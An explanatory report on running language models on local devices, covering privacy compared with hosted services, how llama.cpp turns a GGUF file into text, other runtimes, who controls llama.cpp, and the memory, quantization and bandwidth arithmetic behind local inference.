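# Running AI models on local devices: open-source runtimes, privacy and the loss of central monitoring

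## Running a language model on your own device

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software can use the model. The computer uses the weights to generate new text from the text it is given, a process engineers call inference. Most people don't have the weights on their own machine. They use a hosted service, typing into a website or an app while inference takes place in a data centre that a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic owns or rents.

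The alternative is to run the model on an edge device, which is a machine near the user, such as a phone, laptop or single-board computer. This requires an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, and a runtime, the software that loads the weights and runs the model on the device. Open-source runtimes include llama.cpp, Ollama, Google's LiteRT-LM and ExecuTorch, from the developers of the PyTorch machine-learning library. The usual argument for them is privacy. The llama.cpp website advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits". An API key is a code that identifies a customer to a provider, and telemetry is the usage data that many programs send back to their makers.

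How much privacy a local model provides depends on who might want to read the text. For example, someone might struggle to understand a two-page letter from a hospital consultant and give it to a language model with the instruction "summarise this medical letter".

### The letter goes to a hosted service

The app on the user's laptop encrypts the instruction and the letter and sends them over the internet. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi network, and the internet company behind it, can see that the laptop contacted an AI provider, when it did so and roughly how much it sent, but they cannot read the diagnosis. An employer who owns the laptop may be able to see more, since monitoring software on the machine can read the letter before the app encrypts it. The provider's servers decrypt the letter because, in an ordinary service, the model needs readable text, and from then on the provider holds a readable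 copy. In *LM-METER*, a study of inference speed on phones, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue for local models largely because sensitive data otherwise crosses public networks to a remote data centre, which gives an attacker several places to try to get it.

The provider's software then splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Two pages come to roughly a thousand tokens. Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, including both the letter and the instruction. In the second, called decoding, it writes the summary one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The provider may also run separate filters over the prompt and the reply. It sends the summary back to the laptop and usually keeps a record of the exchange on its servers for a period that depends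 on the provider and the type of account.

The user depends on the provider for access to the model as well as for privacy. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, a study of how llama.cpp developed and who now controls it, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) describe hosted access as a bundle in which the provider owns the computers, chooses which models to offer, charges by the token and limits how fast a customer may send requests. The provider can change any of these terms while the customer's own software stays the same.

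### The letter stays on the laptop

To work locally, the user first installs a runtime and downloads a model, typically a file of several gigabytes, from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Hugging Face can record which internet address downloaded which file, but it never receives the letter. Once the file is on the disk, the user can switch off the Wi-Fi.

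The runtime copies the weights into memory, cuts the letter into tokens and goes through prefill and decoding, as the provider's servers did. The arithmetic is the same kind, though the model is usually smaller and the machine slower. In April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published timings for a model running under llama.cpp. It read a prompt of 20 tokens in 0.4 seconds and then wrote 4,444 tokens in 2 minutes 53 seconds, or about 26 a second. At that rate a summary of 150 tokens would take about six seconds to write. The prompt was too short to show how long the same machine would need for prefill on a two-page letter. Phones have less computing power. Wang and colleagues measured about 17 tokens a second on a Google Pixel 8 Pro with a model of only half a billion weights, which they chose because it was small enough to run on the phone unmodified.

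So far, only software on the laptop has handled the letter: the operating system, the runtime and the program the user typed into. The runtime and that program are often separate. A runtime can run in the background as a local server, which other programs query through a network port, a numbered address for exchanging data. The letter then passes from one program to another without leaving the laptop. In llama.cpp, the command `llama serve` starts such a server, and the developers suggest pairing it with a coding agent, a program that uses a model to read and edit the user's files.

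Data can still leave the device through tool calling. Many models can write requests, in an agreed format, for actions such as reading a file, running code or searching the web, and the program around the model carries them out. If the consultant's letter mentions an unfamiliar drug and the model generates a request for a web search, the drug's name goes to a search engine, even though inference took place entirely on the laptop.

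The word "local" on a product also calls for care, because the product may run some models on remote servers. Ollama is a popular program that builds on llama.cpp and lets people run a model with a single command. Its maker, Ollama (2026), promises that "when running locally, data never leaves the user's own machine", but that promise covers only local use, and Ollama also rents out models on its own servers. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* explains that a model too big for the laptop runs in Ollama's cloud, with the same setup. Someone who picks a larger model in the hope of a better summary may therefore be using a hosted service again, after changing little more than the model's name.

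### What a provider does besides computing

A hosted provider also polices its service. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the developers' approach as defence in depth. They place safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that if one fails, the others may still work. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so a downloaded model keeps it until someone removes it with further training. Refusal is unreliable on its own. In the tests that the report summarises, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards around half the time. Providers therefore add the other layers, which run on their servers and are not included in the download.

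Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). These figures count accounts, and the grounds for a ban include breaches of commercial terms and use from countries the company does not serve, so the rise is weak evidence about how much dangerous use there is. It does show how routinely a provider cuts people off. Users lodged 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, so some of the people it banned had evidently done nothing to deserve it.

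The company also checks uploads for child sexual abuse material by comparing them with digital fingerprints of known images and using classifiers to look for new ones. In those six months it sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, 12,614 of which came from fingerprint matches. Such checks work only on material the provider can read, and the provider has to run them on innocent uploads too in order to find the abusive ones.

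Records also help investigators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic traced a hacking campaign against roughly fifty organisations to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan, China. A US agency may also ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days while it seeks the authority to obtain them. Such a request can cover any text in a chat history, including a medical letter, though Anthropic notes that the request does not by itself oblige it to hand anything over.

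Finally, the provider controls which model people use. It can fix a fault for every user at once by changing the copy on its servers, and it can withdraw a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and barred everyone outside the United States from using them. The company then halted access, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported. No government or company can cut off access in this way to a model file on somebody's laptop. The file stays as downloaded, including its faults, until its owner replaces it.

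Running a model locally removes all of these functions, because each depends on the provider's access to the text or control of the servers. A user could install a filter alongside a local model but could also switch it off, so the filter would help prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse by the user. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarizes the 2026 edition of the international safety report, identifies misuse of open-weight models as especially hard to prevent and trace.

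The patient with the letter has no misuse in mind and will not miss the bans, but they may miss having somebody answerable for the result. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, warned in March 2026 that a local request passes through a long chain of fragile components from different developers, and that what users see is very probably "still broken in some subtle way". He was talking about coding agents, but the same problem would be more serious if a summary left out a dosage without warning. A provider that runs the whole chain can at least test it from end to end.

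### How local models became practical

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted strict terms that ruled out commercial use. Within days someone had posted a link to an unofficial copy on the LLaMA project's public page. The files were of little use to most people because Meta's code required an NVIDIA graphics processor, and Lee and colleagues put the price of a sufficiently powerful one at $1,599 or more.

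Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, removed that obstacle in March 2023 with llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on the ordinary processor and memory of a personal computer. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying notes, which described the project as "hacked in an evening" and offered no assurance that it worked. But Willison had the 7-billion-weight model running on a laptop on the night of 10 March, and the 13-billion version the next morning.

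Two things made this possible. First, a computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor to produce each token, and Lee and colleagues explain that for many local uses this traffic limits speed more than the arithmetic does. It therefore matters less that an ordinary processor does arithmetic more slowly than a graphics card. Second, Gerganov stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16, a technique called quantization that gives up some precision. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Willison, in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, reported a file of 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

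llama.cpp has since become common infrastructure. Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #11*, a newsletter for Linux users, called it "the engine under almost everything local". According to Lee and colleagues, it supported 104 families of models and 17 kinds of hardware interface by March 2026. Ollama and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, both relied on it. ggml-org announced version 1.0 that November in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026).

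The project has also become less of a volunteer effort. Individual contributors made about 65 per cent of accepted changes in the early quarters but about 30 per cent by 2026, and Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face as employees in February 2026. Lee and colleagues conclude that people who run models locally no longer depend on the companies that host models, but do depend on the companies that distribute models, convert them into usable files and set the defaults. That seems right, although the two kinds of dependence differ a good deal in the medical letter example, because a distributor influences which model the patient runs but never needs to see what the patient types.

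Nobody has a reliable count of people who run models this way. The best dated figure comes from Ollama, which in July 2026 claimed 8.9 million developers a month, twice as many as in January, and almost a million new installations a week. The company published these figures when it announced an investment round, and they include people who use its cloud as well as those who run models on their own machines. They also leave out people who use llama.cpp, LM Studio or a phone app without Ollama. Local use is clearly in the millions, but it could be well above or below Ollama's figure.

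For all of these users, local AI is private only from certain parties. Keeping the letter on a laptop hides it from the AI provider and from anyone watching the network. But a court can still order the laptop's owner to produce what is on it, an employer may administer the machine, and another program running there may be able to read the chat history. Local users also give up some capability. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, but the best open-weight models are mostly too large for a laptop. Security becomes the responsibility of whoever owns the device. The loss of oversight largely affects other people, because hackers can also use local models without a provider seeing their instructions.

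## How a runtime turns a model file into text

llama.cpp is a good runtime to follow from the hospital letter to its summary, because it does every step on the user's device, starting from a single file.

### What the model file contains

llama.cpp reads a file format called GGUF. Developers usually build their models in PyTorch, and they or somebody else then run a script that converts the weights to GGUF. The format belongs to ggml, the library of arithmetic routines underneath llama.cpp. Its designers wanted one file to contain everything a program needs to load a model.

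The file begins with the letters GGUF, a version number, and counts of the metadata entries and the tables of weights. The metadata come next, as pairs of names and values. An index then gives the name, dimensions, number format and position of each table, and the weights fill the rest of the file.

One metadata entry gives the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations. Others give sizes, such as the number of layers and the length in tokens of the longest text the developer used in training. The metadata also include the vocabulary, a numbered list of every token the model can read or write. They usually include a chat template too, which is a short script that puts a conversation into the format the model needs. Entries for the author, the licence and the person who quantized the weights are optional. Whoever makes the file fills them in, so they do not prove where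 a model came from.

Earlier formats stored the sizes as a list of unnamed values. A program could not tell which architecture a file contained, and adding a new value made existing files unreadable. Named entries let developers add information without breaking old files.

However, a GGUF file only names the architecture. It does not contain the sequence of calculations, which the ggml project lists as a possible future addition. The entry "llama" is useful because the runtime already includes code for that architecture. A model with a new architecture will not run until somebody writes the code for it, which gives the maintainers of llama.cpp some power over which models work.

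### Loading the model

llama.cpp reads the metadata and then brings in the weights. It can map the file into memory, which means that the operating system treats the file on the disk as if it were already in memory and fetches each part when the program needs it. The server manual for llama.cpp from early 2026 lists mapping as on by default, although direct reads from the disk take priority on systems that support them.

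The runtime also selects which chips do the arithmetic. A backend is the part of llama.cpp written for one kind of hardware or one programming interface. By August 2026 the llama.cpp project page listed 17 backends, including CUDA for NVIDIA graphics processors, Metal for Apple's chips, HIP for AMD's and Vulkan for graphics processors from many makers. Two were still unfinished, one for the Snapdragon chips in many phones and one for Intel hardware. If a graphics processor has too little memory for the whole model, llama.cpp can place some layers there and leave the others to the ordinary processor. Unless the user specifies the split, llama.cpp sets it automatically, aiming to leave about a gigabyte of memory free on each device.

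The runtime then builds a compute graph, a plan of the operations the architecture requires and how they depend on one another. *Key concepts and architecture overview*, a guide from the chip designer Arm, explains that llama.cpp divides this graph into parts and gives each part to the most suitable backend.

### Reading the letter

The program first puts the instruction and the letter into the chat template, which adds markers to show where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Developers choose different markers. NobodyWho, which makes another local runtime, shows that Google's Gemma 4 and Liquid AI's LFM2 need quite different text around the same short exchange. Templates also format the descriptions of any tools the model may call. llama.cpp uses the template in the file unless the user supplies another one. With the wrong template, the input no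 longer looks like the model's training data, and the reply may be worse without any error message.

The tokenizer then replaces the text with token numbers from the vocabulary. A common word often has its own number, while an unusual one, such as the name of a drug, may need several. According to ggml, llama.cpp's tokenizer can be less accurate than a model's original tokenizer. When their outputs differ, the model receives a sequence of tokens that its developer may never have tested.

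Prefill comes next. The runtime turns each token number into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through the model's layers. Most language models use a calculation called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. For each token *i*, an attention layer computes a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. To process token *t*, it also computes a query *qₜ* and compares this with the keys of all the tokens so far:

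output for token *t* = Σ *aᵢ vᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is proportional to exp(*qₜ · kᵢ* / √*d*)

The sum runs over every token up to and including *t*, the coefficients *aᵢ* add up to 1, and *d* is the length of the key. An earlier token contributes more of its value when its key closely matches the query. For example, when the model reaches "twice daily", attention can bring in information from the drug's name earlier in the sentence.

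The keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the runtime stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recalculating them.

All the tokens of the letter are available from the start, so the runtime can process many of them at once. By default, llama.cpp processes up to 512 at a time, so a thousand-token letter takes two batches. Arm says this phase consists mostly of multiplying one matrix by another and is limited by the speed of the arithmetic.

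### Writing the summary

At the end of prefill, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The runtime has to choose one of them as the first token of the summary, a step called sampling. It turns the scores *zᵢ* into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature. At 1 it leaves the model's probabilities as they are, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens.

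By default, llama.cpp removes unlikely tokens before it applies the temperature. A filter called top-k keeps the 40 most likely tokens. Suppose the first four have probabilities of 62, 25, 6 and 3 per cent, and the other 36 share the remaining 4 per cent. The next filter, top-p, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. The first three add up to only 93 per cent, so it keeps four. A third filter, min-p, drops any token with less than a twentieth of the top token's probability. A twentieth of 62 per cent is 3.1 per cent, so it drops the fourth token, which has 3 per cent.

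The three remaining tokens now have probabilities of 67, 27 and 6 per cent. The default temperature of 0.8 changes these to about 73, 23 and 4 per cent, and the runtime uses them to pick one token at random. The same letter can therefore produce two different summaries, unless the user fixes the random number generator's starting seed or sets the runtime to always pick the most likely token.

The runtime then passes the chosen token through the model to produce the next set of scores, a step called decoding. The KV cache covers the earlier tokens, so each step processes only the new one. Arm notes that the main work becomes multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which is limited by memory. The loop continues until the runtime draws a special token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit. To show the summary, the runtime looks up each number in the vocabulary and joins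 the pieces. Some characters take more than one token, so a piece may not be readable by itself.

The user controls all the sampling settings, whereas a hosted provider decides which ones to offer. A program can also give llama.cpp a grammar, a set of rules for the format of the output, and the sampler then rejects any token that would break them. This is useful for tool calling, because another program must be able to read the output. A grammar can guarantee only the format, so a correctly formatted request to search for a drug could still contain the wrong name if the model copied it incorrectly.

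### How other programs use the engine

Many people use llama.cpp only through another program that sends requests to a local server. By default, llama.cpp's own server listens on port 8080 at 127.0.0.1, an address that always refers to the machine itself, so other computers cannot connect unless someone changes the setting. The server does not require an API key by default, so other programs on the same laptop can send it requests.

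In *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints*, the developer mvysny sent requests to one such server in its own format, OpenAI's and Ollama's, and the same loaded model answered them all. The server also accepts Anthropic's format. Software written for a hosted service can therefore often use a local model once the user changes the address it sends requests to. If the patient follows the summary with a question about the dose, the server compares the new prompt with the previous one and processes only the part that has changed.

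Ollama adds a catalogue of models and handles downloads. LM Studio provides a chat window and a local server for other programs. *Nativ* (Willison, 2026) describes a new Mac application that also offers both. LM Studio relies on open engines, but its main application is closed source. Anyone can check the promise of no telemetry in llama.cpp by reading its code, but they cannot check LM Studio's chat window in the same way.

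Programs of this kind can also change engines, the code that does the inference, while users keep much the same commands. In March, Ollama (2026) released a preview for Apple computers that runs on MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, instead of llama.cpp. In June, Ollama (2026) updated this engine and added support for a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, which lets users import models that developers prepared for data centres.

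### Other ways to build a runtime

llama.cpp contains code for every architecture it supports, and a programmer has to write that code separately from the original model. Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *ExecuTorch*, present this as a weakness because it slows down the move from a research model to a working app. Their runtime starts from the PyTorch model itself. An export step records the model's calculations as a graph of fewer than 300 kinds of basic operation. Software for each chip, called a delegate, identifies the parts of the graph that the chip can run and compiles them for it, and the ordinary processor runs anything left over. The exporter also plans where intermediate results will go in memory.

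All of this takes place on the developer's computer. The phone receives a .pte file, which contains the weights and a list of instructions. The runtime on the phone only has to follow the list, so it can be very small. Nachin and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a board with 520 kibibytes of working memory, to run a program that recognises handwritten digits, and the runtime took up 13 to 26 kibibytes of storage. Meta, which employs most of the team, uses ExecuTorch for billions of inferences a day in its apps and in devices such as its Ray-Ban glasses.

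ExecuTorch is less flexible than llama.cpp. Parts of a model compiled for a Qualcomm chip will not run on an Apple one, so a developer may need a separate export for each. Qualcomm's chips also work best with inputs of a fixed size, and the developer has to export the model twice, once for prefill and once for decoding. A GGUF file, by contrast, works on any device for which llama.cpp has a backend. ExecuTorch seems better suited to a company that puts one model in an app for known phones, and llama.cpp to someone who wants to download several models and compare them. In the ExecuTorch team's own tests on two Android phones, neither runtime was faster at everything.

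LiteRT-LM is Google's open-source runtime for language models. It runs models converted to .litertlm files, and Google points users to a Hugging Face collection that includes its own Gemma models as well as Qwen and Phi. LiteRT-LM works on Android, iOS, Windows, macOS and Linux, on small boards such as the Raspberry Pi, and in web browsers. It can use NPUs, chips specialised for machine-learning arithmetic, only on Android and, in preview, on Windows. The tools for Android developers are stable, while those for Apple's Swift language and for web pages are early previews.

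MLC LLM takes compilation further by using TVM, an open-source compiler for machine learning, to generate code for a particular model and type of device. The developer supplies the weights and a target, such as a computer, phone or web browser, and gets back converted weights and a compiled library that an app can load. A compiler can tailor the code closely to the hardware, but Nachin and colleagues point out that developers who use TVM have to learn a separate set of tools for tuning and debugging.

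Apple's MLX is a general machine learning library, so researchers can write and train models in it as well as run them. A companion package loads converted weights and generates text without a separate export step. Apple says MLX works on all computers with Apple silicon, the company's own chips, though it needs macOS 26.2 or later to use the newest accelerators, in the M5. MLX takes advantage of the single pool of memory shared by the processor and graphics processor in these machines. Its code is open, but an app built around it needs a different engine for most Windows computers and Android phones.

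| Runtime | What goes in | What comes out | Main devices | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | GGUF file and a prompt | Text | Computers and phones with any of its backends | Open |
| ExecuTorch | PyTorch model | A .pte file, which a small runtime uses to produce text | Phones, computers, wearables, microcontrollers | Open |
| LiteRT-LM | A .litertlm file and a prompt | Text | Android, iOS, desktops, browsers, small boards | Open |
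| MLC LLM | Weights and a named target | Converted weights and a compiled library for an app | Computers, phones, browsers | Open |
| MLX | Converted weights and a prompt | Text | Apple silicon | Open |

### Who controls llama.cpp

Lee and colleagues studied who maintains llama.cpp by collecting 7,681 merged pull requests (proposed changes that the project accepted) from March 2023 to March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files involved and identified each contributor's affiliation from email addresses, company names and project membership. They argue that control has moved to hardware makers, the project's core maintainers and Hugging Face.

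Part of their case is that individual contributors' share of the changes fell to about 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a share can fall while the number of volunteers rises, and the project's own core team took some of the lost share. It is also hard to know whether an engineer at a chip company wrote a change for the company or for fun.

The evidence on who adds support for new models is stronger. Among the 69 model families with at least five merged changes, the companies that released the models typically contributed none. The core team made 34 per cent of all changes to model support, and people whose affiliation the researchers could not establish made another 30 per cent. Because a GGUF file does not contain the model's calculations, this work determines how soon a new release will run. The core team therefore has influence over that timing, although it may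 see the work mainly as a backlog.

The CUDA backend, which supports NVIDIA's graphics processors, has received about 800 merged changes, nearly twice as many as Apple's backend. NVIDIA's engineers wrote only a minority of these CUDA changes. The most active individual contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads added thin layers that translate CUDA instructions for their own chips.

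NVIDIA has been more active in Vulkan, the backend meant to work on all makers' chips. Its share of changes there rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One change added a feature that works only on NVIDIA hardware, and another contributor asked whether a version for all hardware could follow. NVIDIA can evidently steer improvements towards its own products, but the backend still works on other companies' chips, so NVIDIA influences performance more than it controls access.

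Hugging Face has the strongest position of any company. It has employed Gerganov's team since February 2026, and it contributed the script that converts models from its site to GGUF and the option that downloads them. In *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026), Hugging Face promised that the team would keep "full autonomy and leadership" on technical matters. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, was optimistic because the company had looked after its Transformers library well, and he hoped that more models would work with llama.cpp from the day of release. But the team would find it hard to hold its employer to that promise, and closer integration would make Hugging Face harder to avoid.

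How much this matters depends on how easily people can leave the project. Its licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and publish the result, and some people have. LocalAI's *Model compatibility table*, for example, lists ik_llama.cpp, which split off from the original. The file format doesn't tie people to one engine either. gmlx, an independent runtime, loads GGUF files and runs them with MLX, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains how to load GGUF files back into PyTorch for further training.

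Users can avoid Hugging Face's site too. llama.cpp can open files already on the disk or download them from any web address or from Docker Hub, a rival library. It also has an offline mode that blocks network access. But llama.cpp (*LLM inference in C/C++*) uses Hugging Face by default, which has some influence on where users get their models. If a user names a model without choosing a version, llama.cpp picks the Q4_K_M version when the model's page offers one. This format stores most weights in about four bits, and many people probably run it without considering another.

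The claim that control has moved is therefore right about new models and default choices, but neither Hugging Face nor a chip maker can stop people from using copies of a runtime and model file they already have. Lee and colleagues report no case in which Hugging Face blocked a competitor or held back support for a model. Ollama's move to MLX shows that a large distributor can leave llama.cpp, but Apple controls MLX, which fits their argument about hardware makers.

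Keeping a copy up to date is much harder than making one. Chinese companies alone added nine new models to llama.cpp in the last quarter of 2025 and seven in the first quarter of 2026, and an independent version has to merge this work or redo it. Lee and colleagues propose that developers of large open-weight models be required to supply tested code for at least one backend other than CUDA, and that governments help pay to maintain runtimes. Public money seems the more direct remedy, because independent versions lack engineers' time. The rule for developers would spare volunteers some of the work on each new model, but someone would still have to review the code and repair it when the runtime changed.

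## Fitting a model into memory, bandwidth and battery

llama.cpp picks a compressed version of a model by default for a practical reason: the original is too big for most phones and many laptops. The device has to hold the weights in memory, move them to the processor for every token, and supply the energy for both. Simple arithmetic shows how far each of these restricts the choice of model. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which still turns up in many tests, is a convenient example.

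### How much memory a model needs

A byte has 8 bits, so the weights need this many bytes:

memory for weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which is more memory than most phones have. The Q4_K_M file, which stores the weights at lower precision, is about 4.9 gigabytes, or an average of 4.9 bits per weight.

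The KV cache comes on top of that. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which do the attention calculation side by side, and the cache grows with the number of heads that have their own keys and values:

memory for cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 covers each token's key and value, and the head size is the length of each. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. With 2 bytes per number, every token adds 131,072 bytes. The hospital letter, at about a thousand tokens, needs 0.13 gigabytes, and a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 1.07 gigabytes.

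In each layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads compute queries but share 8 sets of keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. Without it, the cache would be four times as large. Not every developer uses it, so a model with a smaller download can need a larger cache. *Hydra* (Taherin, Taghipour Anvari and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of 13 models tested on three of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and similar machines. By those dimensions, Phi-3.5-mini needs 3.2 gigabytes of cache for the same 8,192 tokens because it shares no keys or values, though it has fewer than half as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B needs less than half a gigabyte.

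The operating system and other apps need memory too. On a phone with 8 gigabytes, the compressed Llama model and a full cache would leave about 2 gigabytes for everything else. Wang and colleagues could not test a model of 1.8 billion weights on a Pixel 6, which has 8 gigabytes, although the weights take up only 3.6 gigabytes at 16 bits. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit for current phones at about 9 billion weights, even with 4-bit compression. Larger models tend to run out of memory or have to use the phone's much slower storage.

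### How quantization shrinks the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, which ranges from 0 to 15 at four bits. To quantize a group of weights, the software finds the lowest and highest, divides the distance between them into 15 equal steps, and rounds each weight to the nearest step. It also stores the step size, called the scale, and the lowest value, called the offset.

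Suppose the group contains four weights, between −0.30 and 0.45. The distance is 0.75, so the scale is 0.05.

| Original weight | Steps above the lowest | Number stored | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.06 | 7.2 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 |

Rounding can change a weight by at most half a step, here 0.025. But one unusually large weight can make the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 3.00, the scale would rise to 0.22, and 0.06 and 0.12 would both be rounded to 0.14.

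Small groups limit this damage, because an outlier affects only the other weights in its group. They also take more memory, since every group needs its own scale and offset. A group of 64 weights at 4 bits each takes 256 bits. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset bring the total to 288 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 would take 5 bits per weight.

llama.cpp's Q4_K format gets groups of 32 for the price of 64. It stores each group's scale and offset in 6 bits instead of 16, and eight groups share two 16-bit numbers that the runtime uses to restore them. The 256 weights in the eight groups then take 1,024 bits, their scales and offsets 96, and the shared numbers 32. That makes 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight again.

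Q4_K_M stores most weights in Q4_K, which takes 4.5 bits per weight, but uses a format of about 6.6 bits for the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, including some in the attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a fifth of the weights use the larger format, which raises the average to 4.9 bits.

IQ4_XS is a newer format that stores most weights in about 4.25 bits each. Before compressing a model, the software runs sample text through it to estimate which weights affect the output most, then keeps the errors in those weights small. Each stored number is a position in a short table of unevenly spaced values, called a codebook, and the runtime has to look up the value before using the weight.

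Most models lose little accuracy at 4 bits. Taherin and colleagues compared 4-bit (Q4_K_M) and 16-bit versions of the same models on two tests of common sense. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points on Winogrande and 0.4 on HellaSwag, and no model lost more than about 2.4 points on either.

Those averages may not hold for other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that a 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two other 4-bit schemes did no better. They suspect that rounding disturbs the layers that handle multi-step arithmetic. Quantization can also change which requests a model refuses.

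Wang and colleagues propose a single score for deciding whether compression is worthwhile. It is the harmonic mean of three ratios between the compressed model and the original:

score = 3 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*p* + 1/*d*)

Here *a* is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's, and *p* and *d* are the speed-ups in prefill and decoding. A harmonic mean falls sharply when any one ratio is low, so a fast model that has lost most of its accuracy scores badly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the older Pythia models averaged 0.98 on easy science questions and 1.26 on GSM8K, which they take as a sign that compression helps more with hard tasks. That conclusion seems weak, because the smaller models did very poorly on GSM8K even before compression, and a ratio between two very low accuracies is little evidence of whether the compressed model is useful.

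### Why memory traffic limits speed

Because an ordinary model needs almost all its weights for every token, memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, sets a ceiling on the speed of decoding:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

This can be checked against measurements by Taherin and colleagues, who ran models of 7 to 8 billion weights in Q4_K_M under llama.cpp on three generations of Jetson board. The third column of the table below divides each board's peak bandwidth by 4.9 gigabytes.

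| Board | Peak bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second | Measured, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Xavier | 137 GB/s | 28 | 13–16 |
| AGX Orin | 205 GB/s | 42 | 22–28 |
| AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 56 | 35–44 |

The boards reached between about half and four-fifths of the ceiling. The formula is too optimistic to predict an exact speed, but it ranks the boards correctly and rules out much faster results. On the Orin, memory traffic while Qwen2.5-7B generated text was 129 gigabytes a second, 63 per cent of the peak, even though the graphics processor was busy almost all the time. Part of the processor's work is probably unpacking the 4-bit numbers.

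Phones have less bandwidth. The Qualcomm chip in Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra, a top-end phone from 2025, supports memory that transfers 8 bytes up to 10.6 billion times a second, or about 85 gigabytes a second. That limits Llama-3.1-8B in Q4_K_M to about 17 tokens a second, so 100 tokens would take at least 6 seconds. Ehsani and colleagues ran that model on that phone, with a prompt of around 100 tokens and a reply of up to 100. The run took well over 10 seconds, most of it spent on decoding. They used only the phone's ordinary processor, which may not be able to use the full bandwidth.

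The maximum speed drops as a conversation grows, because the processor also has to read the KV cache for each new token. With 8,192 tokens in the cache, the phone would have to move 6 gigabytes per token instead of 4.9, which would limit it to 14 tokens a second.

Small models can fall much further short of the speed that memory bandwidth allows. Wang and colleagues ran a half-billion-weight model on a Pixel 8 Pro at 17 tokens a second. The model takes up about a gigabyte at 16 bits, so it used only about 17 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, and the phone's memory can deliver several times that. One likely reason is idle time on the graphics processor. In a timeline of another small model, Gemma-2-2B, the graphics processor sat idle for 21 per cent of a decoding step, mostly waiting for the ordinary processor to prepare data. With a small model, these pauses make up a larger share of the time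 per token.

The ceiling is also useful for checking published speeds. *MobiBench* (Hariharan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3B wrote 225 to 243 tokens a second in llama.cpp on a laptop's NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics processor. The laptop version of that chip has a bandwidth of 336 gigabytes a second, and 3 billion weights in Q4_K_M take up nearly 2 gigabytes, so the ceiling would be about 170 tokens a second. Gemma 1B, a model a third of the size, reached only 150 to 167 on the same chip. Either the Llama file was much smaller than its name implies or the measurement was wrong.

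### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the processor reads only some of the weights for each token. Parts of each layer are split into many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token.

OLMoE-1B-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, stores 6.9 billion weights but uses only a little over a billion for each token. On the Galaxy S25 Ultra, its upper limit is over 100 tokens a second, compared with about 20 for a dense model of the same total size, which uses all its weights for every token.

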